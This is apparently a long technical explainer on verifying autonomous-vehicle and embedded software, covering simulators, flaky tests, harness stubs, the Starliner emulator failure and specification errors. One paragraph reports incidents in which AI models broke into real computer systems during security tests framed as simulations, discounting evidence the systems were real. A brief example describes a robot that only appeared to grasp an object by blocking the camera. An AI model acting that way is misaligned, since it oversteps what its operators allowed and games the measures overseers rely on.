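A lidar is easier to model than a camera. It sends out laser pulses and measures the distance to whatever reflects them, so between plain walls its ideal readings follow from geometry. Ivanov and colleagues used this in *Case Study: Verifying the Safety of an Autonomous Racing Car with a Neural Network Controller* (2020). They trained a dozen neural networks to steer a small racing car using lidar distances, and verified them together with models of the car and the lidar.

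The verification tools of the time could handle about 40 laser rays, but a typical scan has 1,081, so the researchers had to give the controller a much coarser scan than the sensor can provide.

The researchers then drove the physical car. In surroundings similar to the modelled ones, verification results correlated strongly with safe driving, which is good evidence that a proof about a model can be informative about a real vehicle. The trials also revealed patterns of lidar faults that ideal geometry does not include. For example, a pulse that strikes glass or polished metal can bounce away and never return, and the reading may then suggest open space where there is a wall. The researchers proposed using these patterns to train more robust controllers. The evidence comes from one small car and is of little use for predicting behaviour in surroundings unlike the modelled ones.

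### Simulators as executable models

A simulator is a model that a computer runs step by step. It contains equations for the vehicle, code that produces sensor data and a script for the surroundings, so it can have all four kinds of modelling error.

Two accurate simulators should agree about the same test. Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, checked this with PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, two commercial simulators used in the car industry. They tested PeVi, a system that warns drivers about pedestrians but does not brake. A search program varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed to find near misses and collisions. In each simulator, it made 40 runs of 150 minutes each and produced 400 scenarios. A scenario counted as unsafe if PeVi also failed to detect the pedestrian. The researchers then ran every scenario in the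 other simulator.

| Scenario found in | Verdict there | Number | Unsafe in the other simulator | Safe in the other simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | unsafe | 229 | 78 | 151 |
| PreScan | safe | 171 | 38 | 133 |
| Pro-SiVIC | unsafe | 236 | 212 | 24 |
| Pro-SiVIC | safe | 164 | 0 | 164 |

The two simulators gave the same verdict on 94% of the scenarios found in Pro-SiVIC but only 53% of those found in PreScan. Chance alone would produce about 47% agreement if each simulator's share of unsafe verdicts stayed the same.

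The disagreements came from both dynamics and sensors. Of the 151 scenarios that went from unsafe to safe, 106 changed because the car and the pedestrian no longer came close. In the other 45, they still came close, but PeVi now detected the pedestrian.

This happened although the researchers had tried hard to make the tests identical. They used the same PeVi software and a straight road with no buildings or shadows. Some differences remained, such as the pedestrian's clothes and running style and a range of mountains on one horizon. About one in five messages between Pro-SiVIC and PeVi also went missing, so the researchers ran each Pro-SiVIC scenario 20 times and used the most common result.

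Engineers using the two simulators would also have looked for different faults. Most of the unsafe scenarios in PreScan involved a car travelling faster than 68 km/h, while the pedestrian's walking direction explained most of those in Pro-SiVIC. The only consistent finding was that PeVi failed in every scenario at 72 km/h or more.

These figures probably overstate how often the simulators would give different verdicts in everyday driving, because the search targeted borderline situations, where a small difference can change the verdict. The study also included no physical car, so it cannot show which simulator was closer to reality.

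### Tests whose outcome changes between identical runs

A simulator can also give different results when engineers repeat a test without changing anything, and they call such a test flaky. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) reports that Amini and colleagues measured flakiness in several set-ups for testing automated driving. In some of them, up to 74% of tests were "hard flaky", meaning that they passed on some runs and failed on others. "Soft" flakiness, in which the measured values vary, affected between 4% and 68% of tests. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Osikowicz and colleagues found about a third of driving scenarios in the simulator CARLA to be potentially flaky. They attributed this to unintended randomness in the simulator, for example from bugs and image rendering.

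The randomness does not always come from the simulator. Valle and colleagues studied three systems in which it has different sources:

- An industrial lift controller runs in a deterministic simulator, but the controller itself uses a randomised search to assign lifts.
- A wheeled robot varies because of the simulator's physics, the time its network takes to process images and delays in messages between its parts.
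- A robot arm runs on GR00T N1.7, a model from Nvidia that turns images and written instructions into movements. The model starts from random noise each time it generates an action.

The source of the variation affects how engineers should handle it. Fixing the random numbers so that every run is identical makes a failure easier to study. But the arm's randomness is part of the product, so a fixed sequence would test only one of the arm's many possible behaviours.

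A single run of a flaky scenario can pass even though the scenario sometimes fails. If it fails 30% of the time, the chance of seeing no failure is 70% after one run and about 3% after ten. If it fails 1% of the time, 30 runs will all pass about 74% of the time, and about 300 runs are needed for a 95% chance of seeing even one failure.

Valle and colleagues measured how repeating tests affects the time and reliability of debugging. Their program takes a failing test and looks for a shorter version that still fails, repeating the important candidates to confirm the result. On one of the wheeled robot's circuits, with 10 repetitions per check, the program took about 2 hours on average, and the shortened tests reproduced the failure 56% of the time. With 30 repetitions, it took 3.3 hours and the rate was 100%. With 40, it took 12 hours and the rate was 95.5%. The researchers dropped a setting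 of 50 because single attempts could take more than a day. Each average comes from only five attempts, and the best setting varied between systems.

Repeating a test in the simulator shows how often the software fails there. The failure rate on the road may not be the same, because timing delays in a desktop simulation differ from those on the car's computer.

### Using several simulators

Since simulators disagree, some researchers run the same test in more than one. *Two is Better Than One* (Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues, 2023) combined two general-purpose simulators to test lane-keeping software. The researchers compared the predictions with results from a digital twin, a simulator built to replicate one specific vehicle, here a 1:16 scale electric car. The pair predicted failures in the twin better than either simulator did alone. However, the researchers used the twin in place of the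 physical car, and the twin is itself a model.

Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025), in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, used two simulators together to search for failures. Their program generates winding roads and favours those on which the car leaves its lane in both simulators. They tested it on three lane-keeping networks and three simulators, using the third simulator to check the results. A failure counted as valid only if it occurred in all five repeated runs in the third simulator. On average, 70% of the failures found by the joint search were valid, compared with 65% when they ran separate searches and merged the results, and 47% when they searched in only one simulator.

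Part of the ensemble's advantage over a single simulator comes from the study's design. The ensemble's failures had already occurred in two simulators and had to recur in only one more, whereas a failure found in a single simulator had to recur in two others. Validity also depended heavily on the combination of simulators and network, with one pair of simulators reaching 99% with one network and only 26% with another. More than half of the failures found in a single simulator did not recur in the others, so it is worth reproducing any reported failure in another simulator before starting a repair.

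Requiring simulators to agree reduces false alarms, but it can increase false passes. If the car leaves its lane in one simulator but not in another, the ensemble classifies the failure as an artefact, even though the simulator that showed it may be the accurate one. A team deciding whether a car is safe to release would do better to investigate any failure that occurs in even one simulator. Agreement is also weak evidence if the simulators share an omission. The three in this study all showed a dry asphalt road in sunny weather, so none of them could have exposed the wet-road error.

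Running everything several times is slow, since a detailed simulation can take minutes. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) saves time by predicting when a simple simulator will be good enough. In one of its tests, an emergency-braking system faces a crossing pedestrian. The detailed simulator, CARLA, produces lidar data for the software to interpret, while the simple one gives it the obstacles' true positions. The researchers first run a sample of scenarios in both simulators and train a classifier to predict whether the two verdicts will match. The program then uses the simple simulator when the classifier predicts a match and the detailed one otherwise.

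In the same testing time, this method found 2.1 times as many failures as testing only in the detailed simulator, counting only failures that the detailed simulator confirmed. It also used 31% fewer detailed runs. Its worst error is to send a scenario to the simple simulator when only the detailed one would have shown a crash. The simple simulator gives the software perfect perception, so the missed failures could include those caused by the trained component.

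### Comparing the model with recorded drives

None of these simulator studies compared its results with those of a full-size car on a road. The direct way to do so is to record a real drive, recreate it in the simulator and measure the differences. Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco report that Wagner and colleagues did this and attributed the remaining error mainly to offsets in the sensor model. Engineers can correct such an offset once they have measured it.

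A recording shows only what happened on that drive, however. If the software under test brakes earlier than the original driver did, the recorded images no longer match the car's position, and the recorded traffic cannot react to the change. The simulator has to generate the missing images and reactions, which nobody has compared with reality.

Recordings also contain few of the extreme situations that matter most for safety. In ordinary traffic, drivers rarely brake as hard as they can. If the hardest braking in a set of recordings is 3 m/s², the data fit a car with a maximum of 4 m/s² as well as one with a maximum of 6 m/s². An engineer could not work out which figure to use from thousands of hours of such driving, but could do so from a few emergency stops on a wet test track.

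## What can go wrong when a harness replaces parts of the system with stubs?

A simulator replaces the car's surroundings, but to check the software, engineers usually have to replace some of the car's own components too. Some components are too large for the verifier. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) ran eight verifiers for C programs on neural network code in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, and the tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. A camera detector can have dozens of layers, so anyone who checks the braking code with such a tool has to leave the detector out. Other components are hardware that a desktop program cannot call, or contain functions that the verifier does not support. Sometimes the real component is in use elsewhere during the test.

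A stub that replaces a missing component is often only a few lines long, and it can be wrong in the same ways that a model of the road can.

### A harness for the braking code

The harness below is for bounded model checking. The code under test is the real function `brake`, which here returns a deceleration of 6 m/s² whenever there is an obstacle ahead.

```c
float camera_delay(void) {              // stub for camera and detector
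    float t = any_float();
    assume(t >= 0 && t <= 0.2);         // always answers within 0.2 s
    return t;
}

void harness(void) {
    float v = any_float();              // free input: speed in m/s
    assume(v >= 0 && v <= 15);          // assumption about the speed
    float gap = 25 - v * camera_delay();

    while (v > 0) {                     // loop limit: 30 rounds of 0.1 s
        float next = v - 0.1 * brake(gap);
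        if (next < 0) next = 0;
        gap = gap - 0.1 * (v + next) / 2;
        v = next;
    }
    assert(gap > 0);                    // the property
}
```

The speed is a free input, so the verifier considers every value that the variable can hold, whereas an ordinary test would set one value, such as 15 m/s. The assumption then discards all runs with a speed outside the range from 0 to 15 m/s. The stub produces a delay in the same way, with a free value and an assumption. The verifier replaces the loop with 30 copies of its body, which is enough because braking from 15 m/s takes 25 rounds. The assertion states the property that some of the gap must remain when the car has stopped.

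The worst run is the original example, with a speed of 15 m/s and a delay of 0.2 s. The car stops with 3.25 m to spare, so the verifier returns "holds".

The real detector sometimes takes 0.5 s because it shares a computer with other programs. With that delay the car needs 26.25 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 3.9 m/s (14 km/h). The verifier could not have found this collision because the stub never produces a delay above 0.2 s.

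The assumptions and the loop limit can also hide faults. If someone mistyped the upper speed limit as −15, no speed would meet both conditions, and the verifier would return "holds" without examining any runs. If the loop limit were 20, some tools, depending on their settings, would discard every run in which the loop had not finished by then. A car travelling faster than 12 m/s needs more than 20 rounds to stop, so its runs would never reach the assertion, and the result would cover only slower cars. Many tools can add a check that the loop has finished, which would fail here and reveal the problem.

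### Stubs that allow too little or too much

The camera stub is too restrictive, because the real detector can do something that the stub cannot. A check that uses such a stub misses some of the real system's runs. If one of those runs ends in a crash, the result is a false pass.

A stub that allows too much causes false alarms instead. Suppose the real detector always answers within 0.3 s, so the car always stops within 23.25 m. If the stub allows delays of up to 10 s, the verifier will report a crash that cannot happen.

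One stub can have both faults. For example, a detector stub might return an arbitrary distance each time the braking code calls it, but always return it instantly. The reported distance can jump from 25 m to 3 m and back. No real obstacle moves that way, so false alarms are likely. Because the stub never responds late, the check also misses the collision caused by the slow detector. Engineers who see many false alarms may conclude that the check is strict and overlook that it leaves out late responses.

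Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, measured both effects in ordinary software, Android device drivers. They started with 200 warnings from two bug-finding tools, 40 of them real bugs and 160 false alarms. For each warning, a large language model wrote a harness around the suspicious code. Frama-C/Eva, a sound analyser, then checked whether the error could occur in that harness. If the error could not occur there, the system dismissed the warning.

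When the language model could choose the input values, the system dismissed 9 of the 40 real bugs. In eight of those cases, the harness had allowed too few values for an input. The researchers then required each numerical input to cover every value its type can hold, and the number of dismissed bugs fell to one. The first version also dismissed more false alarms (116 compared with 99), so a team that judged the two versions by how many warnings they dismissed would have chosen the one that missed more bugs.

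A harmful restriction can look reasonable. In one of the drivers, the code rejects any value above 16 and then uses the value to decide how many entries of a 16-entry table to fill. An attacker can supply a huge negative number, which passes the check because it is below 16. The code then stores the number in a shorter integer type, where it can become 17, and writes past the end of the table. The value lies between 0 and 16 in normal use, but a harness limited to that range would exclude the attack, and the analyser would correctly find no error for the inputs the harness allows.

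The finished system left 58 of the false alarms in place. In 21 of these, a stub or simplified function model omitted limits that the real function enforces. In nine, the harness called a function directly, skipping a check that the real callers make.

### Tightening a stub to silence an alarm

False alarms take time to investigate, so engineers have a reason to tighten loose stubs. Suppose the camera stub at first allows any delay up to 1 s, and the verifier reports a crash in a run with a delay of 0.45 s. The engineer has never seen the camera take that long, calls the run unrealistic and lowers the limit to 0.4 s. The worst stopping distance is now 24.75 m, and the verifier returns "holds". But the alarm was justified, because the real detector can take 0.5 s. The engineer didn't measure the camera and chose 0.4 s because it made the property hold.

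*Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines this step in detail. Its system checks ordinary programs one function at a time. Language models propose a contract for each function, stating what the function requires from its callers and what it guarantees in return. When the system checks a caller, a stub based on the contract can stand in for the function.

In an example from Sun and colleagues, a function reads four bytes from memory without checking that four bytes are there. The model checker reports an error for any shorter block of data. Adding the requirement "at least four readable bytes" to the function's contract removes the error. This requirement states a real rule of the program if every caller already provides four bytes, but it hides a bug if some caller can provide only three. The model checker gives the same result in both cases because it doesn't examine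 the callers. Sun and colleagues therefore write that the disappearance of a counterexample "carries no information on its own".

They propose four conditions for accepting a tighter contract:

- It must exclude the false counterexample.
- It must leave at least one possible run.
- It must not exclude any other counterexample, unless someone has shown that one to be false as well.
- No known caller, and no run of the real function behind a stub, may violate it.

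Their program only approximates these conditions. It does not enforce the third, which would also cover counterexamples that the model checker never listed.

The researchers tried the system on 600 functions of VibeOS, an experimental operating system written largely with AI. It made 611 attempts to refine contracts and rejected 95 proposed tightenings, though these might not all have hidden a bug. The trial also shows why tightening is tempting. The model checker produced 3,670 counterexamples, which the system reduced to 43 reports by merging duplicates and filtering out implausible ones. The researchers confirmed 21 of these reports as bugs.

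### An experiment with 89 known defects

*Do Unit Proofs Work?* (Amusuo, Patil and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct measurement of how often harnesses miss real faults. It covers four operating systems for small embedded devices (FreeRTOS, Zephyr, Contiki-NG and RIOT), none of which contains trained components. Companies including AWS and Arm have reported using bounded model checking on individual parts of their code, but before this study they had published little about how they chose stubs and limits.

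The researchers selected 89 known memory errors, such as reading past the end of a buffer, from a public database of vulnerabilities. They put the errors back into the code, mostly by removing the checks that had fixed them. One researcher handled the errors while others wrote 73 harnesses for the affected parts without knowing what the errors were.

The harness writers began each harness by setting every loop limit to 1 and running CBMC, a widely used bounded model checker for C. If needed, they raised the limits or enlarged the input data until the harness covered every reachable line. If CBMC reported an error that came from an unknown input or a missing function, they added the weakest assumption or simplest stub that removed it. They then looked for ways the real program could violate that assumption. A harness was complete when it covered all reachable lines and no unexplained errors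 remained.

| Result | Defects | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Found with the harness as written | 66 (74%) | |
| Found after an extension | 8 (9%) | 4 needed higher loop limits, 1 needed longer text inputs and 3 needed another source file |
| Missed | 15 (17%) | in 10 cases CBMC ran out of memory, 2 involved a function that CBMC does not support, 1 required a timer event, 1 was in code that had changed substantially and 1 had no known cause |

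The harnesses also exposed 19 previously unreported defects. Twelve were reads outside a buffer and five were writes outside one. At the time of the study, developers had fixed five of the 19, all rated highly severe.

The loop limits failed because the researchers raised a limit only when some line would otherwise not run. A loop that copies text into a 20-character buffer runs all its lines in the first iteration but overflows only in the twenty-first, so verification could cover every line and still wrongly pass the code. Four of the five defects that needed higher limits on loops or text length involved copying text in this way.

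Nine of the 89 defects could show up only if the harness included a source file that it had left out. Adding the file exposed three of them. In the other six cases, the larger program exhausted the computer's 188 GB of memory, so using fewer stubs is not always practical.

Of the 113 stubs, all but eight modelled only the real function's return value and ignored any changes the function makes to its inputs. This is often enough for checking memory errors, but it would be a poor basis for checking whether a car brakes on time. More than half of the assumptions about variables were that a pointer is not null (that it refers to some data). The researchers had no automatic way to check their assumptions against the rest of the program, so they examined the ones that seemed least likely to hold, relying on experience and intuition.

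The detection rate of 74% may be somewhat optimistic because the harness writers knew that each function had contained a defect. This could have made them more persistent, although the fixed procedure had a clear stopping point. The median harness took only 72 minutes to write and 25 seconds to run.

FreeRTOS already had harnesses for eight of the same parts, written by the project's own engineers. These included every source file that the code could reach, so they needed fewer stubs and were closer to the real program. They also ran more slowly and covered less of the code. In one, an incorrect assumption fixed the length of a network packet at an invalid value, so the code rejected every packet early and the check covered only 10.76% of the lines. Another harness covered 5.75%. Even project experts can write a harness whose "holds" result doesn't apply to most of the code. The comparison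 involves only eight harnesses, and coverage is what the researchers' own procedure was designed to raise. But anyone who had looked at the coverage reports could have noticed these two errors.

### Stand-ins for mathematical functions in neural network code

Code that runs a neural network often calls mathematical functions such as the exponential or the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which C programs get from the standard math library, math.h. A verifier that has no definition of these functions needs a stub for each one. The simplest stub can return any number. With that stub, the true property "tanh(x) is at most 1" fails verification, because the stub allows tanh to return 7.

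In *NeuroCodeBench*, Manino, Menezes and colleagues (2023) ran six verifiers on 607 properties of neural network code and its building blocks. All six gave many wrong answers, and the researchers named incomplete support for math.h as a likely reason.

The 2025 study expanded the set to 912 checks with known answers, 180 of which call mathematical functions. Manino and colleagues ran these 180 first with the verifiers' own treatment of the functions, then with C code for the functions from two public libraries, MUSL and CORE-MATH. The table counts the checks on which a tool returned "holds" or "violated", whether or not the answer was correct.

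| Verifier | Own treatment | With MUSL code | With CORE-MATH code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 169 | 57 | 120 |
| Pinaka | 127 | 58 | 67 |
| ESBMC | 66 | 54 | 35 |
| PeSCo | 3 | 37 | 7 |
| CPAchecker | 0 | 27 | 4 |

The other three tools never answered more than 13 of the 180.

CBMC and Pinaka answered fewer checks with MUSL, but it removed nearly all of their incorrect answers and hardly changed the number of correct ones. On the full set of 912 checks, every wrong answer from these two tools had been a false alarm, as one would expect from stand-ins that allow too much. PeSCo and CPAchecker answered more checks with MUSL, but most of their answers were wrong. ESBMC, which had made no mistakes without MUSL, answered fewer checks with it, probably because it had more code to analyse.

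Using real library code instead of stubs is therefore not a reliable fix, and the code also has to come from the library that the deployed system uses. The C standard leaves the exact results of these functions to each library, so a proof that uses MUSL may not hold for a car whose computer runs a different library.

The tools have changed since these experiments. After the 2023 release, several developers corrected their verifiers, and wrong answers on the original set fell sharply. The larger set is still difficult. The 2026 version of ESBMC gave no wrong answers on it but solved only 114 of the 912 checks.

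### A spacecraft tested with an emulator

Replacing a component can hide faults in physical test programmes as well as in proofs. In December 2019, Boeing launched its Starliner capsule on its first orbital test flight, which carried no crew. The software involved was conventional, not learned from data.

Starliner's crew capsule flies attached to a service module, which carries thrusters and separates from the capsule shortly before re-entry. The software identifies the thrusters and valves through a table called a jet map. It needs one map while the two parts are attached and another for the service module after separation. According to SpaceNews, the documents describing the thruster controller's interface mentioned only the first map, so the second was missing. Boeing could have discovered this by testing the software with the real controller, but that controller was in use for a test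 firing of a service module, and the emulator used instead did not reveal the omission.

Emulators are prone to this kind of failure. If a team builds an emulator from the same documents as the software, any requirement missing from the documents will be missing from both, and the tests will pass anyway.

Boeing's engineers found the error during the flight only because the capsule's clock was also wrong. It was 11 hours off, which made the capsule miss a planned engine burn and prompted NASA and Boeing to review the software for other phases of the flight. They sent up a correction about three hours before landing. Without it, the service module could have struck the capsule. Aviation Week's *Starliner Gives Boeing A Hard Lesson In How Not To Verify Software* quotes a member of NASA's safety panel on "the potential for catastrophic spacecraft failure".

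Boeing had missed the clock error because its launch test stopped too early, as a check with a low loop limit can. Boeing had divided the mission into short pieces for testing because a full run from launch to docking takes more than a day. The launch test ended when the capsule separated from the rocket, just before the first engine burn that depended on the clock.

An independent review led to 61 corrective actions, including end-to-end tests with emulators close enough to the flight system to expose problems. Boeing also decided to specify the exact hardware required for each test and to run tests from launch to docking and from undocking to landing.

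Engineers can also assume that part of a system is simulated when it is real. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Anthropic's AI models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic faulted the models for discounting evidence that the systems were real, but neither the company nor its testing partner had known about the connection. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a careful check of all internet access beforehand would have helped to reveal it.

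### Checking a stub against the real component

A stub is easier to check if its author writes down its contract. For the camera stub, the contract could be that if there is an obstacle within 25 m, the detector reports its distance, in metres, within 0.2 s. The detector team then has a requirement to test. According to Sun and colleagues, a result obtained with stubs applies to the complete program only if every call meets the replaced component's requirements, the real component fulfils its contract, and the stub reproduces all the component's effects on the rest of the program. In the braking example, the real detector does not fulfil its contract.

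After an alarm, engineers can put the real component back and repeat the run that failed. Sun and colleagues' system does this automatically, then checks whether the function's callers could supply the failing inputs, and finally tries to reproduce the failure by running the compiled program from a high-level entry point. These steps expose stubs that allow behavior the real component would not.

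They do not help with a "holds" result, which comes with no failing run to repeat. To find out whether a stub allows too little, engineers have to test its contract directly. For the camera, they could run the real detector on the car's own computer, under heavy load, and record the longest delay. A single delay of 0.5 s would disprove the contract, but no number of fast answers would prove it. The engineers could instead make the braking code independent of the camera's speed by having it apply the brakes whenever no answer arrives within 0.2 s of an image. A slow detector could then not delay braking any further, although the car would sometimes brake unnecessarily.

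Engineers can test the harness as well. Li and colleagues check automatically that each input still has its full range when the real code starts, and that the analysis reaches the suspicious operation without skipping earlier steps. With these checks, and with the language model allowed to repair its harness, their system dismissed none of the 40 real bugs. They developed the checks on the same 200 warnings, though with a different language model, so the system may do worse on new code. A simpler test is to add an assertion that must fail, such as "1 = 2", at the end of the harness. If the verifier still returns "holds", no run reaches the assertion.

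At least one test should use no stubs. For the braking car, this means driving towards a dummy on a test track with the real camera, detector, computer and brakes. This quickly exposes faults that affect every run, such as a detector that reports feet instead of metres. It can still miss rare faults, as repeated simulator runs can. Engineers can make one such fault, a slow detector, more likely to show up by overloading the car's computer during some drives.

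## How can the stated property differ from what was wanted?

Even if the model is accurate, every stub behaves like the component it replaces and the verifier is sound, a "holds" result can be a false pass. The verifier checks only the property that an engineer wrote down, which may not express what people wanted.

Hollander (2025), in *Spec bugs*, defines this kind of error as "a failure of the stated requirements to capture what we actually want", and considers it perhaps the biggest killer in AI-based autonomy. He supports this with individual cases, and his company sells testing tools for automated vehicles.

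### Kinds of specification error

Some specifications omit a requirement, and a verifier cannot report violations of a requirement that nobody wrote. In one of Hollander's cases, a delivery robot stood still and kept a woman in a wheelchair from getting onto the pavement. He suspects that nobody had thought a robot doing nothing could be unsafe.

An engineer can also have the right requirement in mind and translate it wrongly into logic. Suppose the car should brake when a pedestrian or a cyclist is less than 25 m ahead, and the engineer writes

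`pedestrian || cyclist && gap < 25`

In C, `&&` ("and") binds more tightly than `||` ("or"), so this condition covers cyclists within 25 m and pedestrians at any distance.

A property is vacuous if it holds only because the situation it describes never arises in the check. "The car stops for every obstacle" holds in any model without obstacles. Contradictory assumptions have a similar effect. If one file sets the brakes' deceleration to at least 6 m/s² and another, written for wet roads, sets it to at most 5 m/s², no car meets both. As with the mistyped speed limit in the previous section, the verifier then returns "holds" for every property, even "the car hits the obstacle".

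Sometimes people cannot define what they want, so they state something measurable instead. Nobody has a formula for "drives safely", but a team can count near-collisions per kilometre. A trained system may then satisfy the measure without achieving the goal. Hollander mentions a robot that only appeared to grasp an object because it was blocking the camera's view.

### Repairing the braking property

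An engineer might start with the requirement that whenever the detector reports an obstacle, the car stops before reaching it. In temporal logic, a notation for how events follow one another, this becomes

G (detected → stops),

where G means "at every moment" and the arrow means "if … then". An if-then statement is true whenever its first half is false. The property therefore holds for a car whose detector never reports anything, even one with its camera unplugged.

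The first repair removes the detector from the property, which now requires the car to stop before reaching any obstacle ahead. A car with a blind detector now fails. But this version works only if the model represents actual obstacles separately from the detector's reports and includes every kind the car will meet. The car also cannot satisfy it at 15 m/s, because a child can step out 12 m ahead and the car needs 21.75 m to stop.

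The engineer therefore limits the property to obstacles that have been in view since the car was at least 25 m away. The car in the example can satisfy this property. The new assumption is that someone can define "in view" for fog, darkness and a pedestrian half hidden by a van. The property also no longer covers the child. A careful driver would have slowed down beside the parked van, so slowing down there needs its own requirement.

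A car that never moves satisfies all three versions. To rule it out, the engineer adds that the car must move off when the road is clear and may brake hard only for an obstacle. The braking requirement also rules out full braking for a drifting plastic bag, if "obstacle" is defined to exclude plastic bags. The requirement to move off is wrong when an ambulance is about to cross, because the car should then stand still even though the road is clear.

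After these repairs, the property depends on the terms "obstacle", "in view" and "clear". The engineer sets each one as a variable in the model, but on the road the car has to infer them from camera images, and nobody can state exactly how.

### Robustness as a stand-in for correct perception

No known formula takes the brightness of each pixel and returns "contains a pedestrian". If engineers had one, they would not need to train a network. Verifiers therefore usually check a property that engineers can write down, called local robustness. For an image x₀ that the network labels c, and a small number ε, the property is:

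for every image x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i, the network also gives x the label c.

This property is worth checking because faint noise that a person would not notice can change a network's label from "pedestrian" to "road". But the property does not require the label to be correct. Suppose a detector misses 100 of 1,000 photographed pedestrians, and small changes never alter any of its answers. The verifier returns "holds" for all 1,000 photos, including the 100 where the detector misses the pedestrian. Even a network that always answers "no pedestrian" is robust for every image and every ε.

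Engineers can fix part of this by requiring the network to output the label that a person gave the photo, rather than the network's own label for it. The 100 misses then count as violations. This works only for photos that someone has labelled, and the result covers only images very close to them. For a greyscale image of 32 × 32 pixels, changing each pixel by at most one brightness level gives up to 3¹⁰²⁴ images, or about 10⁴⁸⁸, out of a possible 10²⁴⁶⁶. Most of the rest are meaningless noise, but some are ordinary scenes. If a pedestrian in a dark coat moves one pixel to the left in front of a pale wall, the pixels along her outline may change by 150 levels. The property does not cover that image, or the same pedestrian in rain or low sun.

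A larger ε covers more images but can make the property require the wrong label. Suppose a distant pedestrian at dusk is only two brightness levels darker than the road. Making her pixels one level lighter and the road's one level darker erases her from the image, but the property still requires the label "pedestrian" if ε is one level.

Some driving software has no separate detector to which such a property could apply. In end-to-end systems, one trained network handles most of the task. Hollander writes that developers of these systems often start with almost no specification beyond imitating good human drivers but driving more safely. The scenarios and checks they add over time in effect become the specification. He adds that missing requirements are obvious once found, but that nobody can list them all in advance.

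### Specification errors in 24 open-source projects

The most detailed count of mistakes in stated properties comes from ordinary software. *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues, November 2026) examined how open-source projects use two bounded model checkers, CBMC for C and Kani for Rust. The researchers found 1,602 candidate repositories, removed copies, tutorials and benchmarks, and chose 12 projects per tool from the remaining 457. They favoured popular, mature projects from a range of fields, including encryption, operating systems and databases.

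These projects contained 2,005 verification artifacts, each made up of a harness with its source files, settings and any contracts. Scripts counted the assumptions, stubs and loop limits. A language model categorized the stated properties and flagged any that seemed to differ from their intended meaning, and one researcher reviewed the flagged cases. The team also ran every artifact, usually with limits of 15 minutes and 6 GB of memory.

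| Artifacts that use | All | C (CBMC) | Rust (Kani) |
|---|---|---|---|
| assumptions about inputs | 63% | 78.7% | 32.7% |
| stubs | 31.2% | 44.8% | 5.0% |
| explicit loop limits | 54% | 68.9% | 25.3% |

The median harness had seven lines and one assumption. Among harnesses that set loop limits, the median highest limit was two. Nearly half of the stubs were contracts that the project had verified separately, so they are safer than the hand-written stubs in the previous section.

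Tool defaults largely determined which built-in properties the projects checked. Nearly all the default checks were on, but the C projects used only about half of the optional ones and the Rust projects used none. For example, only two of the 12 C projects checked for memory leaks. A requirement can therefore go unchecked because nobody changed a setting.

Kolyakov and colleagues found specification errors in 35 harnesses across ten projects. In 24 of them, the property itself was wrong. One example comes from s2n-tls, a library for encrypted connections. The harness should check that a function combines a high byte and a low byte into one number:

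```c
assert((hi << 8) | lo == *dest);
```

The expression `hi << 8` multiplies the high byte by 256, and `|` is meant to add the low byte. But C evaluates `==` before `|`, so the program first compares `lo` with the result, then combines the 0 or 1 it gets with the shifted high byte. Suppose `hi` is 1 and `lo` is 2, so the correct result is 258, but the function stores 0. The comparison gives 0, and combining that with 256 gives 256, so the assertion passes because C treats any non-zero number as true. The assertion can fail only when the high byte is zero. Parentheses around `(hi << 8) | lo` would fix the assertion.

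In the other 11 harnesses, the error was in the conditions that determine which runs the verifier examines. This one comes from a Rust library for x86-64 processors, and A and B are two different addresses:

```rust
let p = addr != A || addr != B;
kani::assume(p == panic_mode);
```

No address can equal both A and B, so `p` is always true. In the proof that the code runs normally, `panic_mode` is false, so the assumption requires true to equal false. The verifier therefore discards every input, and the proof passes without checking anything.

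Eight of these 11 harnesses had an error like this one, in which a condition selects the wrong inputs. In the other three, contradictory or ineffective conditions kept the verifier from reaching an assertion or left the assertion checking nothing. Of the 24 harnesses with a wrong property, eight were meant to check that a function left some data unchanged, but they saved the data's address instead of its contents, so they compared the data with itself. Three used `=`, which assigns a value, where they needed `==`, which compares two.

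Of the 35 faulty harnesses, 34 still passed. The study counted errors in the harnesses, not bugs in the code being verified, so some of these passes may be correct by luck. The faulty harnesses make up less than 2% of the total, but this is probably an underestimate, because the language model may have overlooked some errors. The method also could find only mistakes visible in the harness, so it would miss a requirement that had been left out.

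### Detecting vacuous results

*LASA* (2025), a paper on checking the security of computer chips, gives the standard definition of vacuity: a system satisfies a formula vacuously if the formula is true of the system and some part of the formula has no effect on the result. To test the braking property for this, a tool replaces "stops" with "false" and runs the verifier again. The altered property,

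G (detected → false),

means that the detector never reports an obstacle. If the verifier returns "holds" again, the original result was vacuous. This simple substitution works when the part occurs only once in the formula, and repeated parts can be much harder to check.

*Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) quotes Beer and colleagues' finding that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously when engineers first verified a new hardware design, and that these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, its specification or its modelled surroundings. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), commercial model checkers now include vacuity detection as standard, but nothing equivalent exists for ordinary test suites. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) applies the idea to recorded runs of physical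 systems. By its definition, a test drive on an empty road satisfies the braking property vacuously.

Vacuity detection misses properties that are weak but not vacuous. If an obstacle detector reports only one obstacle in a thousand, the altered property fails, so the original counts as meaningful.

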